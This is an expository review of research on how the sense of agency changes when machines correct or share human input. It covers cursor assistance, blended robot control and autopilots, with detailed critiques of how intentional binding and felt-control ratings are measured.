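# Sense of agency when a machine corrects imprecise human input

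## Sense of agency and the correction of human input

Sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and their effects on the world. People have it during most of what they do, from turning a tap to typing a word, but seldom notice it. Many machines now alter a person's input before it takes effect, for example by steadying a mouse, filtering the signals to a prosthetic hand or nudging a steering wheel. This often improves performance, but psychologists and engineers have found conflicting results on how it affects the sense of agency.

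Suppose a person with an unsteady hand tries to click a small icon. Without help, the cursor would stop beside it. Software predicts where the person is aiming and pulls the cursor onto the icon, so the click succeeds.

When software moves a cursor the last centimetre to an icon, the task succeeds, but this does not show how much the result depended on the person's input. To find out, one can ask what would have happened if the hand had moved differently. The person chose the icon if a different movement would have sent the cursor to another one, but contributed nothing if the cursor would have ended up in the same place whatever the hand did. Neither the success of the task nor its dependence on the input establishes whether the person feels that they clicked the icon.

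A person's sense of agency can be wrong in either direction. In *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, Moore (2016) gives the example of placebo buttons: at many pedestrian crossings a timer changes the lights, and most people who press the button don't notice that it does nothing. The opposite error occurs in anarchic hand syndrome, which affects some patients with frontal lobe damage. According to the entry on sense of agency in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, these patients reach for nearby objects but experience the movement as involuntary and not their own.

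Moore also separates two levels of the experience. The feeling of agency is the background sense of being in charge that accompanies a voluntary movement when the person is not thinking about it. The judgement of agency is the person's conclusion about who or what caused an event, and it draws on beliefs and context as well as on the movement. Someone alone in a room who acts and gets a surprising result may lack the feeling and still judge that they did it, since nobody else was there. The person with the unsteady hand might sense the cursor sliding away from them and still claim the click, or might sense nothing odd but stop claiming it after learning about the software.

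Felt control is a person's answer when asked how far they controlled or caused an outcome. This answer reflects the judgement of agency more than the feeling of agency. Researchers try to measure the feeling indirectly, mostly through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

### Forms of input correction

Input correction is any change a machine makes to a person's command before it takes effect. The experiments use several kinds, which differ in what the person still controls.

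A machine can correct human input by ignoring wrong commands. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had people steer a dot that moved across a screen at constant speed. Each tap of the left or right key turned the dot by 10 degrees, and the aim was to get it into a square in one corner as fast as possible. In half of the trials, whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the square, the program discarded any key press that would have turned it away. This prevented some mistakes, but the person had still ordered every turn the dot made.

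A machine can also carry out the operator's command but reduce its error. For example, if the hand strays four centimetres from the right path, the tool might stray only one. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes a similar system, which combined an ideal work trajectory with the operator's own.

In the cursor case, the correction pulls the pointer toward a target. In 2012 Coyle, Moore and colleagues, in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, tested an algorithm that shifts the pointer partway toward the nearest target each time the mouse position updates. Participants could pick either of two targets, one on the left and one on the right, so the software had to infer the choice from the movement. At the mild and medium settings, the pull worked only while the person was moving the mouse. At the high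 setting, once the cursor had left the start area, it kept moving to a target even if the hand stopped.

With that last setting, the machine adds a movement the person has not made instead of adjusting one they have. In *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) ask what happens to the sense of agency when a person starts an action and a computer finishes it. They place such cases on a range from pointer smoothing to fully automatic flight decks. At the automatic end, they review a flight simulator study in which the computer handled the whole conflict with another aircraft while the participant watched.

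Roboticists mostly work with blending. It is a type of shared control, an arrangement in which the executed command depends on both the person's input and the machine's. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, used the common formula for a robot arm that people steered with a joystick:

output = α × machine command + (1 − α) × human command

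The arbitration weight α is the machine's share of the combined command, ranging from 0, where the person alone determines the output, to 1, where the machine alone does. At α = 0.5 the two commands count equally. If the person then pushes straight to the right while the machine's command points straight ahead with the same strength, the arm moves diagonally, 45 degrees away from the direction the person asked for. At α = 0.25 the deviation is about 18 degrees.

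The effect of α depends on how the person's command compares with the machine's, so the formula doesn't support reading α = 0.5 as "half the control". When the two commands are the same, α has no effect on the movement. When they are opposite and equally strong, α = 0.5 stops the arm. The person's control also depends on which features of the command are blended. Collier and colleagues blended only the direction. The joystick still set the speed, except very close to the goal, and the arm stood still when nobody was pushing the stick. Their participants could therefore decide when to move and when to stop, even at α = 1.

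A little algebra shows how the other forms relate to this one. Subtracting the machine command from both sides gives

output − machine command = (1 − α) × (human command − machine command)

so if the machine's command happens to be the correct one, blending *is* error-shrinking, and α = 0.75 turns four centimetres into one. The program that Wen and colleagues wrote also fits, with "no turn" as the machine command and an α that jumps to 1 for the wrong key presses and back to 0 for the rest. Many robotic systems likewise vary α from moment to moment, and raise it as they become more confident about the person's goal.

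### What the comparator model predicts

According to the comparator model, which grew out of research on motor control, people have a sense of agency, the experience of an event as their own doing, when the predicted result of their action matches the result they perceive. When a person forms a goal, the brain issues a motor command to reach it. A copy of that command, the efference copy, goes to an internal model, which predicts how the movement will turn out and what it will look and feel like. The brain then compares this prediction with the perceived result. A mismatch weakens the sense of agency, and a large enough mismatch eliminates it.

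For input correction the implication seems plain. Someone presses the left key, expects the dot to turn, and the dot goes straight on. In the case of blending one can even say how large the departure will be, since

output − human command = α × (machine command − human command)

Felt control should therefore fall as α rises, but only to the extent that person and machine disagree. Collier and colleagues use the same idea when they suggest that a robot could continuously measure the angle between the user's command and the executed command as a proxy for one component of the sense of agency. Limerick and colleagues similarly reason that more assistance may make a person's motor predictions less accurate, but they add that this explanation needs further investigation.

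In the comparator model, the brain predicts the result of an action from the command it sent, and a tremor is presumably not part of that command. If so, the uncorrected cursor violates the prediction, and software that filters out the tremor brings the result closer to what the person expected. A mistaken key press is different, because the brain did send that command. In the model, departures from the intended command reduce the sense of agency, but a joystick or mouse registers only the hand's actual movement, including any tremor. A proxy computed from the joystick signal would therefore count the removal of a tremor as a loss of agency, which seems wrong.

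According to the encyclopedia entry, the internal model may represent a machine as well as an eye or a limb. A person who has used a sticky cursor for a month may therefore have learned to predict its pull, and would then feel no mismatch. So the comparator model alone gives a firm prediction only for corrections that are unfamiliar and that override what the person meant to do.

The model may also not explain control over outside events at all. Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, point out that it emerged from studies of the sensory consequences of bodily movement, while the standard experiments on agency concern events in the environment. When software moves a cursor, the hand still goes where the brain sent it, so agency over the movement may be intact while agency over the cursor is in question. The encyclopedia entry raises a more basic problem. A perfect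 match gives the comparator an output of zero, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of having done something. The entry adds that people sometimes work out that they caused an event only after it has happened, which a prediction made beforehand cannot explain.

### What cue integration predicts

Cue integration takes in that after-the-fact reasoning. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, propose that people weigh several cues to agency, some from the motor system and some from outside it, by how reliable each one is. They take the idea from research on perception. People who judge the size of an object by sight and touch together lean on sight, and when experimenters degrade the visual information, touch gains influence. The rule that fits this behaviour is a weighted average:

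estimate = w₁ × cue₁ + w₂ × cue₂

Each cue's weight is the inverse of its variance (how much its readings scatter) divided by the sum of all the cues' inverse variances, so the weights add up to 1 and noisier cues get smaller weights. Moore and Fletcher use Bayes' rule to extend the scheme to include what a person expected beforehand.

In one experiment, a key press produced a tone with either high or low probability. When the tone was likely, people perceived their key press as shifted toward the time of the tone even on trials without one, so prediction alone was enough to cause the shift. When the tone was unlikely, the shift appeared only if the tone sounded.

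Success at a task also seems to be a cue that people use after the fact to judge their agency. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), people steered a dot past obstacles to a square that switched unpredictably between white and blue. They succeeded if the square was white when the dot arrived and failed if it was blue. People reported more control over the dot after a success, even though the steering was almost identical in both cases.

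Input correction typically lowers the motor cue, because the result matches the command less closely, and raises the success cue, because the result is better. In a hypothetical example, each cue is an estimate of control from 0 to 1. Without correction, the motor cue is 0.8 because the cursor follows the hand, and the success cue is 0.3 because the person keeps missing. Correction lowers the motor cue to 0.4 and raises the success cue to 0.9. The success cue has a variance of 4 in both cases.

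| Variance of the motor cue | Weight on the motor cue | Felt control without correction | Felt control with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reliable prediction) | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 16 (unreliable prediction) | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The same correction lowers felt control in one setting and raises it in the other. In general, it raises felt control when the ratio of the motor cue's variance to the success cue's variance exceeds the ratio of the motor cue's loss to the success cue's gain (here 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67). People should resent the pull when they can predict precisely what the cursor will do, and welcome it when a shaking hand or a lagging system prevents them from doing so.

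Wen and colleagues designed their dot task to test this contrast. They reasoned that if people judge agency mainly by the link between action and feedback, they will feel less control when the program discards some of their key presses, but if they infer control from doing well, they will feel more. The experimenters also delayed the dot's response to each key press by 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds to vary how well people could predict its movement.

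Cue integration covers more cases than the comparator model, partly because its weights can be adjusted after an experiment to fit either a rise or a fall in the sense of agency. An experiment therefore tests it only if the experimenter has set the reliability of the cues in advance. Moore and Fletcher themselves call the evidence indirect and suggest manipulating the reliability of two cues independently. The averaging rule also assumes that the cues measure the same thing in the same units, and it isn't obvious that a well-predicted movement and a hit target do. Still, cue integration gives a reason to expect that help could increase felt control for a person whose hand shakes, and it specifies the conditions under which this should happen.

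Some designers of assistive AI build systems to increase a person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions can influence what happens, regardless of what the person reports feeling. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, list measuring agency as an open challenge in modelling how people and computers interact. If correction can increase felt control while removing options, or reduce it while adding them, a designer who improves either felt control or empowerment may worsen the other.

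## How felt control is measured, and what the measures can show

Intentional binding and ratings of felt control can move in opposite directions in the same people on the same trials, so whether an experimenter finds that assistance "reduces the sense of agency" depends on which measure they chose.

### The Libet clock

The first binding experiments used a clock. Participants watched a dial on a screen, whose hand went round once every 2,560 milliseconds, and then reported where the hand was pointing when a certain event occurred. Benjamin Libet had used such a clock in the 1980s to study when people become aware of intending to move. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras adapted it in 2002 to test whether an action and its effect seem to shift toward each other in time.

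People misjudge the time even of single events, so the method needs baselines. Coyle and colleagues describe four measurements, each of which the participant typically repeats 40 times:

- The person presses a button, nothing follows, and they report the time of the press.
- The person presses a button, a beep follows, and they report the time of the press.
- A beep sounds by itself, and the person reports the time of the beep.
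- The person presses a button, a beep follows, and they report the time of the beep.

Each measurement gives an average error, the perceived time minus the actual time. (Coyle and colleagues print this subtraction the other way round, but their figures fit only this order.) Binding is then

action binding = press error with a beep − press error without a beep

outcome binding = beep error without a press − beep error with a press

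total binding = action binding + outcome binding

In the first experiment, 18 people caused a beep either by pressing a key on a keypad or by tapping the inside of their own arm, where a contact microphone detected the vibration. The beep always came 250 ms later. The average errors, in milliseconds, were as follows.

| Input | Press or tap, no beep | Press or tap, beep follows | Beep alone | Beep after press or tap |
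|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keypad | −4.10 | 2.71 | 16.46 | −19.64 |
| Own arm | 3.43 | 33.08 | 14.28 | −65.54 |

With the keypad, people placed the press 4.10 ms too early when nothing followed and 2.71 ms too late when it caused a beep, a shift of 6.81 ms toward the beep. They placed a lone beep 16.46 ms too late and a beep they had caused 19.64 ms too early, a shift of 36.11 ms toward the press (the last digit differs because of rounding). Total binding was 6.81 + 36.11 = 42.92 ms. After allowing for the baseline errors, the 250 ms gap seemed to last about 207 ms.

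For taps on the arm, total binding was 109.47 ms, and 15 of the 18 people showed more binding with the arm than with the keypad. Coyle and colleagues concluded that people have a greater sense of agency when they use their own skin as the button. They may be right, but they didn't ask anyone how much control they felt. A tap on the arm is also felt in both the arm and the finger, which could have made it easier to judge when the tap happened. Baseline errors did not differ significantly between the two inputs, so people were about equally accurate on average, but their judgements may not have been equally precise.

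The standard deviation of keypad binding was 67 ms, larger than the average, so the method suits comparisons across a group better than judgements about one person. It is also slow, as two conditions took 320 trials and about 70 minutes. Total binding may even combine two unrelated things. *Method matters* (Silver, Tatler and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the shift of the action did not correlate with the shift of the effect. It also cites a study in which the speed of the clock changed the amount of binding. The most serious limitation for research on assistance is that nobody can watch a clock and steer a cursor at the same time.

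### Interval estimation

Interval estimation measures felt control without the clock. The person acts, an effect follows after a delay that varies from trial to trial, and the person estimates the delay. Ebert and Wegner (2009) used this method with a joystick in *Time warp*. Participants saw pictures of graspable objects, such as an apple or a pencil, and chose whether to push or pull. After 100, 400 or 700 ms, the object grew or shrank as if approaching or moving away. Participants then estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 900 ms in steps of 100. Their practice trials used ten different delays, which was meant to keep them from guessing that the main experiment had only three.

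The average estimate was 413 ms when the object moved in the same direction as the joystick and 452 ms when it moved in the opposite direction. Ebert and Wegner interpreted the shorter estimate as a sign of stronger binding.

The method suits visual tasks because people can keep their eyes on what they are doing, and it needs only one block of trials per condition. The price is that each estimate is a single number:

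estimated interval = perceived time of effect − perceived time of action

If a person's estimate of the time between an action and its effect falls by 39 ms, they may have perceived the action as later, the effect as earlier, or both. Or perhaps neither shifted, and they judged the whole interval as shorter.

Demonstrating binding requires comparing an active condition with a suitable baseline, so an estimate that is too short is not enough by itself. *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) criticises studies that treat the gap between estimated and real time as binding. Ebert and Wegner's participants acted voluntarily on every trial, so the 39 ms is a difference in binding between two conditions, and the amount of binding in each is unknown.

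Some experimenters ask people to reproduce the interval with key presses instead of giving a number. Silver and colleagues tested online whether the two methods agree. Some participants pressed a key and waited for an on-screen button to move, while others watched a drawn hand press a button that then turned green. The delays ran from 200 to 2,600 ms. If binding occurs, people who act should judge the interval to be shorter than people who only watch do.

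Silver and colleagues kept data from 136 of their 210 participants. At five of the seven delays, the difference between acting and watching depended on the method. With numerical estimates, the difference appeared at 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800 ms, and with reproduction it appeared only at 200 ms. In each case the people who acted gave longer judgements, the opposite of the expected effect. Silver and colleagues attribute this to their watching condition, in which the drawn hand moved instantly and gave the interval an unusually clear start. That flaw may explain the direction of the effects, but it doesn't readily explain why the two methods gave different results, because both shared it.

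### Rating scales

Ratings measure felt control directly. After each interval estimate, Ebert and Wegner asked participants how much it felt as if their joystick movement had caused the object to move, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). They asked for the estimate first because binding effects are small and asking about authorship first might have disturbed them.

In other experiments, researchers ask participants how much control they had over the outcome, or whether they felt they were acting intentionally. These questions can have different answers. If software moves the cursor the last centimetre onto an icon, a participant might say that they caused the click and intended it, but did not control how the cursor got there. Asking after every trial can pick up differences between trials, but it keeps reminding participants what the experiment is about. Asking once at the end relies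 on memory and averages over the whole experiment.

Expectation affects how people rate their authorship. In the joystick experiment, the direction in which the object moved did not depend on what the participant did, but people rated their authorship at 4.10 when the directions happened to match and 3.35 when they did not. They expected a pushed object to move away, and gave higher ratings when it did.

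Ratings of control also respond to success, as in Oishi and colleagues' steering experiment. *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency* (Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues, 2020) lists further evidence that people credit themselves with pleasant outcomes. Input correction produces more hits, so it could raise ratings without making anyone feel a closer connection between hand and cursor. If the comparator model is right, the effect of pleasure at a hit is an error in the rating, but if cue integration is right, it is part of what the rating should measure.

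Such influences may also affect binding, though many researchers prefer it because they expect it to be free of them. Hoerl and colleagues cite an experiment by Yoshie and Haggard (2013) in which binding depended on whether the outcome was positive or negative, but they also cite later work that casts doubt on this effect.

The two measures overlap to some degree. In the joystick experiment, people whose ratings rose most when the directions matched also tended to show the largest change in binding (r = 0.45). At the longest delay, however, a match still raised the ratings by 0.60 points but changed the estimates by only 12 ms, which could easily be chance. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024) reports no significant correlation between binding and scores on a sense-of-agency questionnaire, in patients or in healthy participants. This is weaker evidence against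 a link, because the questionnaire asks about agency in general, while binding is measured from particular key presses.

### Does binding measure agency?

Haggard and colleagues compared three conditions, as Hoerl and colleagues describe. In the first, participants pressed a button when they chose. In the second, a magnetic pulse to the brain made their hand twitch. In the third, they heard only the click of a sham pulse. In each condition, a tone followed 250 ms later. Participants perceived voluntary presses and tones as closer together and twitches and tones as further apart, while the perceived timing of clicks and tones did not shift. Haggard and colleagues inferred from these differences that the mind binds intentional actions to their effects, and that this binding is part of how people experience their own agency.

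In Buehner (2012), participants watched a machine press a button and then heard a tone, and they still perceived the two events as closer together in time. The effect was weaker than when they pressed the button themselves, but it was significant. Since nobody intended the press, a causal link appears to be enough to produce the effect. Buehner later pointed out a problem in the 2002 comparison. Because a twitching hand, unlike a button, isn't the sort of thing that makes a tone sound, participants in the twitch condition could reasonably conclude that the experimenter had produced both events. The conditions therefore differed in whether the first event seemed to cause the tone, as well as in whether anyone intended the first event.

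One reply is to subtract the part of binding that causation explains. In a 2017 experiment by Borhani, Beck and Haggard, binding occurred even when the experimenter pressed the participant's finger onto the button, but voluntary presses produced more of it. On this view, the surplus measures agency. Suzuki, Lush, Seth and Roseboom (2019) then used virtual reality to match what participants saw and felt when acting and when only observing. Binding was equally strong in both conditions, leaving no surplus.

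Hoerl and colleagues propose a single mechanism for all of these effects. People assume that causes lie close in time to their effects, so they perceive two events as closer together once they believe that one caused the other. On their account, voluntary action often increases binding because it strengthens this belief. For example, someone who presses a button at a moment of their own choosing has better reason than an onlooker to think that no hidden event produced both the press and the tone. The account also fits an experiment by Desantis and colleagues (2011), in which binding shrank or vanished when participants caused a tone but believed that another person had caused it.

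Other findings are consistent with both views. Binding falls when people act under coercion or hypnosis, as a measure of agency should, but people in both situations may also believe less firmly that they are the cause. The question is still open in the recent literature. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* (2024) describes binding as occurring whenever cause and effect are linked, even when experimenters control for agency and intention. *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* (2025) reports the same criticism but also cites substantial research in which binding appears only after voluntary actions.

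Buehner's experiment with a machine makes it hard to maintain that binding occurs only where there is agency. It is less certain whether agency adds to binding when the causal link is equally clear, and Suzuki's result suggests that it adds little or nothing. If people show less binding with a corrected cursor, they may therefore feel less in charge of it, or they may only be less sure that reaching the target causes the beep.

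### When ratings fall and binding grows

Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, took both measures on the same trials. Participants watched a circle grow on screen and pressed the space bar to stop it. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but if it turned red first they lost the maximum. They played alone in one condition and, in another, with "Bobby", a smiling avatar that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a program set to respond on 30% of trials, and only once the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size.

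A tone sounded at the key press, and the circle changed colour 600, 800 or 1,000 ms later. Participants held down the space bar for as long as they thought this interval had lasted. They then rated their control over the outcome on a slider from 1 ("No Control") to 100 ("Full Control"). A second experiment used slightly longer delays and added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act. For the comparison with Bobby, Le and colleagues analysed only the trials in which the participant had stopped the circle. A ratio below 1 in the table means people reproduced the interval as shorter than it was.

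| Condition | Reproduced ÷ actual interval, first experiment (123 people) | Same, second experiment (102 people) | Rated control, first experiment | Rated control, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.98 | 0.89 | 68.7 | 71.6 |
| Bobby watching | not tested | 0.87 | not tested | 69.7 |
| Bobby able to act | 0.91 | 0.84 | 63.5 | 62.0 |

When people had a partner who could act, they reported less control, but the intervals they reproduced were shorter. Le and colleagues interpret the shorter intervals as stronger binding, and so as a stronger implicit sense of agency. They suggest that binding strengthened because pressing the key was more of a choice when the partner might have pressed it instead, and because people had more need to tell their own actions from the partner's. They suggest that ratings of control fell because people consciously divide responsibility among everyone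 who could have acted.

The evidence is stronger for the fall in ratings than for the increase in binding. Ratings fell by 0.28 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second, and the combined Bayes factor favored a difference over no difference by more than 1,000 to 1. For binding, the differences were 0.24 and 0.28 standard deviations, and the combined Bayes factor was only 3. The second experiment also gives little support for Le and colleagues' claim that binding grew only because Bobby could act, since binding with an active Bobby did not differ significantly from binding with Bobby watching.

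Le and colleagues collected these data online with interval reproduction, one of the methods that Silver and colleagues found to give conflicting results. The problem affects this design less because the same people reproduced the same delays in every condition, so any constant lag in releasing the key cancels out. Le and colleagues did not check whether the difference also appears when people give numerical estimates.

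In one condition of the first experiment, the circle stopped by itself and participants only watched. They had no control, yet their average rating of felt control was 32 out of 100, so a rating of 60 can't be read as feeling 60% in control.

The experiment shows that a machine can lower felt control merely by being able to step in, which matters for assistance that is always on standby. It does not test input correction, because Bobby never altered anyone's key press. When participants pressed the space bar in time, the circle stopped, with or without a partner.

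### Sharing one cursor with a person or a program

In Woolford and Suzuki's *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026), students held motorised arms that moved a cursor on a screen, and used the cursor to press one of two virtual buttons. A tone followed after 300, 500 or 700 ms, and they estimated the delay. They controlled the cursor alone, with another student or with a program. In both shared conditions, the cursor sat midway between the partners' positions, and the motors pulled each hand toward it.

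This is blending with α = 0.5, applied to positions. On each trial, the program picked a button at random and continually set its own position so that the midpoint moved straight toward that button. It could therefore cancel most of what the person did. Although the person's nominal share was half, they had only a little influence over the path and none over which button the program chose.

At the end of the hour, the students rated how strongly they had felt that they were pressing the button intentionally, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 2.57 when they worked alone, 0.24 with another student and −2.24 with the program. Their time estimates, averaged over the three delays, were 495 ms alone, 518 ms with another student and 488 ms with the program, and the type of partner had no significant main effect in the 41 people analysed. If binding followed the ratings, the estimates should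 have been clearly shortest alone and longest with the program.

Within the human pairs, binding did vary with the ratings. Woolford and Suzuki compared the 22 students who agreed that they had pressed the button intentionally with the 19 who disagreed. For each student, they subtracted the average estimate alone from the average estimate in human pairs. A lower difference indicates stronger binding, and the difference was 0.82 standard deviations lower among those who agreed. Students who tended to move toward the final button before their partner also showed stronger binding than those who followed. This fits a 2022 meta-analysis that Woolford and Suzuki cite, in which Zapparoli and colleagues found that followers in joint tasks often had less agency on both kinds of measure.

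The paper's title adds "but not in human-computer dyads", which overstates the evidence. All but two participants gave negative ratings for the program, so there was no group with a strong sense of agency to compare with the rest. The experiment could not test whether binding varies with ratings when the partner is a program.

Woolford and Suzuki's explanation is that binding depends on how well people can predict the moment of the press. Although the program took over the movement, it moved the cursor smoothly and regularly, so its timing was easy to predict. However, in both shared conditions people overestimated the short delays and underestimated the long ones more than they did alone. With another student, for example, they judged 300 ms as 387 ms on average. Sharing the cursor apparently made people less able to tell the delays apart, an effect that mostly doesn't show up when only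 overall averages are compared.

Earlier experiments had found a sharper difference between human and machine partners. In a study by Obhi and Hall (2011), which Limerick and colleagues review, participants tapped to produce a tone alongside a hidden person or a computer. Binding occurred with the human partner but not with the computer, even on trials where participants believed they had caused the tone. According to *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, the participant had in fact caused it every time. Grynszpan and colleagues (2019) physically coupled participants to a person or a robot and found binding with both, though less with the robot. Their robot sometimes led and sometimes gave way, which Woolford and Suzuki think may have made its timing harder to predict. If so, the earlier differences may have been due more to the machine's regularity than to its being a machine.

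### Applying the measures to assisted action

Coyle and colleagues measured binding in assisted pointing, and Berberian and colleagues measured it with an autopilot. In the pointing task, participants estimated the time between hitting a target and hearing a beep. The software had finished pulling the cursor before that interval began, so the estimates concern the link between the hit and the beep rather than the link the software altered, between the hand and the cursor.

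A change in binding can show that assistance altered something about how people perceived the hit and its effect, but not that they noticed a mismatch between their movement and the cursor's. Assistance also changes when the cursor arrives and how predictable that moment is, and either could change binding by itself. An experimenter could address this by replaying the same cursor path to a person whose hand is still and subtracting the binding found there. Unchanged binding is poor evidence that control is intact, since Woolford and Suzuki's program took over nearly the whole movement without changing the average estimates.

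Ratings can show how much control people are prepared to claim. To keep success from influencing the ratings, an experimenter can compare only trials that ended in a hit, or ask about control before showing the result. It also helps to ask separately about the cursor's movement and the outcome, since correction may lower felt control over the movement and raise it over the outcome.

Neither measure can show how much the outcome depended on the person's input. Ebert and Wegner's participants claimed more authorship when an object happened to move in the same direction as they moved the joystick, although the joystick had no influence on the object's direction.

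## Experiments that measured intentional binding under assistance

In one experiment, binding weakened when a computer gave people more help with pointing. In another, it weakened when an autopilot took over more of a flying task. In a third, a motorised handle pushed people's hands as they reached for a target, and binding was weakest when the push went toward the wrong target, at least at short delays. All three experiments tested healthy adults, and none showed that the help improved performance.

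### Assisted pointing

In the second experiment by Coyle and colleagues, participants moved a mouse cursor into a start area in the middle of the screen and then clicked one of two targets, each 35 pixels wide, 810 pixels to the left or right. They could wait as long as they liked before starting, but then had to hit the target as quickly and accurately as possible. A beep sounded 150, 400 or 700 ms after the hit, and participants estimated this delay.

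One parameter set how strongly the software pulled the cursor toward the nearest target. It was 3 for mild assistance, 6 for medium and 9 for high. In a fourth condition, the software was off. The 24 participants each completed 36 trials per condition and took the conditions in a different order from one another.

| Assistance | Mean error, estimated minus actual delay (ms) | Standard deviation (ms) | Change from the level before (ms) | p value of the change |
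|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.78 | 70.70 | | |
| Mild | −16.32 | 82.03 | +0.46 | 0.97 |
| Medium | +9.93 | 85.92 | +26.25 | below 0.01 |
| High | +4.53 | 79.54 | −5.40 | 0.68 |

A higher error means a longer estimate, and so weaker binding. Coyle and colleagues found a single significant change in binding, between mild and medium assistance, although they had expected it to weaken gradually as assistance increased. They proposed that a computer may be able to help people up to a tipping point without reducing their sense of agency.

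The evidence for a tipping point is thin. The overall test for any difference between the four conditions gave F(3,69) = 2.74 and p = 0.05, right at the usual threshold. This test assumes that the change from one condition to another varies across people by the same amount, whichever two conditions are compared. The t statistics reported for three of these changes imply unequal standard deviations of about 63, 42 and 63 ms. The usual correction for this inequality raises the p value, and even a small increase would take it above 0.05.

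The standard deviations in the table are large compared with the change of 26 ms, probably because of lasting differences between people, some of whom give long estimates in every condition. Since everyone took part in all four conditions, the average change should be compared with how much the change varied from person to person. From mild to medium, the average change was 0.63 times its standard deviation, a moderate effect.

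The spread in the data casts more doubt on the claim that nothing changed before or after the step from mild to medium assistance. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −26 to +27 ms between no assistance and mild, and from about −32 to +21 ms between medium and high. A steady rise of 10 ms per level would fall inside the intervals for all three steps, so the data are compatible with the gradual loss that Coyle and colleagues originally expected.

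The paper compared only neighbouring levels of assistance, so it did not directly test assisted against unassisted pointing. It also describes negative errors as a high sense of agency and positive errors as a loss of it, but without a passive baseline, only the differences between conditions can be interpreted.

To use a tipping point, a designer would also need to know how much each level of assistance improves performance, but the paper reports neither speed nor accuracy. If the mild setting barely helped, it would be unsurprising that it did not change binding. In pilot studies, many people did not notice the difference between the mild and medium levels of assistance. In the main experiment, an experimenter asked participants after each block whether they had noticed any problems, and Coyle and colleagues concluded from the comments that people could tell all three assisted conditions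 from the unassisted one.

The targets lay on opposite sides of the screen, so the software was very unlikely to misidentify which one the person wanted. Coyle and colleagues chose this design on purpose and left the effect of wrong guesses to later research.

In an experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan, which Limerick and colleagues review, participants pointed with a joystick under low, medium or full control, pressed a trigger, and estimated the time until a blue circle appeared. When they missed the target, binding weakened as automation increased, but it did not follow this pattern when they hit it. This makes Coyle and colleagues' result harder to interpret. They excluded anyone who missed repeatedly, so their data come mostly from hits, yet binding still weakened.

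### An autopilot that takes over decisions

Participants in the pointing task always made the click themselves, so whatever weakened binding presumably happened before it. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) found a similar but much stronger effect with a simulated autopilot.

Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in flying, watched an aircraft follow a flight path on a screen. When another aircraft got in the way, the computer marked it with a red circle. Avoiding it required choosing a new heading, dialing it in with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. The experimenters varied how much of this the computer did.

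| Automation level | Chooses the heading | Dials it in | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A green light and a short sound marked the moment of engagement. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, a message showed whether the conflict was resolved, and participants estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. They did nine trials at each level, three per delay. After each block of nine, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

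With each increase in automation, time estimates grew longer and ratings fell. Both effects were large, with a partial eta squared (the share of variance a factor explains once other effects are set aside) of 0.69 for the estimates and 0.79 for the ratings.

At the first three levels, the interval began with the same keypress by the same person, so binding must have depended on what the person had done beforehand. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and planning an action contribute to the sense of agency, along with the match between intended and actual results, and they see this as support for cue integration. But people who have just picked a heading may also be more absorbed in whether it will work, and people tend to judge time as shorter when their attention is on something other than time. Such a difference in attention could lengthen the estimates under automation without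 any change in agency.

The experiment did not involve input correction. The computer carried out every command exactly as entered, and no movement needed steadying. As the levels rose, the computer took over first the decision and then the work of carrying it out. Software that pulls a cursor to the target a person has chosen leaves the decision to that person, so the nearest comparison is the step from level 2 to level 3, where the person stops dialling in the heading but still presses the button.

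At the fourth level, participants pressed no key and timed the interval from the light and sound. The missing movement could explain their longer estimates. In *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, Kong and Aberkane (2024) compared voluntary movements, passive movements and external sensory events. Intervals seemed no shorter after voluntary movements than after passive ones, but they seemed shorter after either kind of movement than after the external event. This explanation does not apply to the rise in estimates across the first three levels.

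Berberian and colleagues also correlated each participant's time estimates with their ratings across the four levels of automation. The average correlation was −0.84, so longer estimates went with lower ratings, and they took this as support for binding as a measure of agency. But each correlation rests on four points, and each measure moved steadily in one direction as automation increased. Any two quantities that do this will correlate strongly, even if they are otherwise unrelated. For example, the series 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 10 correlate at 0.89. A more informative test would be whether the people whose ratings fell most also lengthened their estimates most.

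At the 750 ms delay, automation made no significant difference to the estimates. This is a problem because most binding experiments use shorter delays, and Limerick and colleagues cite evidence that binding for a simple button press breaks down beyond 650 ms. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a time window that depends on the task and the delays people experience in it. A simpler explanation may be that automation made people lengthen their estimates by a fixed percentage, for whatever reason. The effect would then be a third as large at 750 ms as at 2,250 ms, and easy to miss with only three trials per delay at each level of automation.

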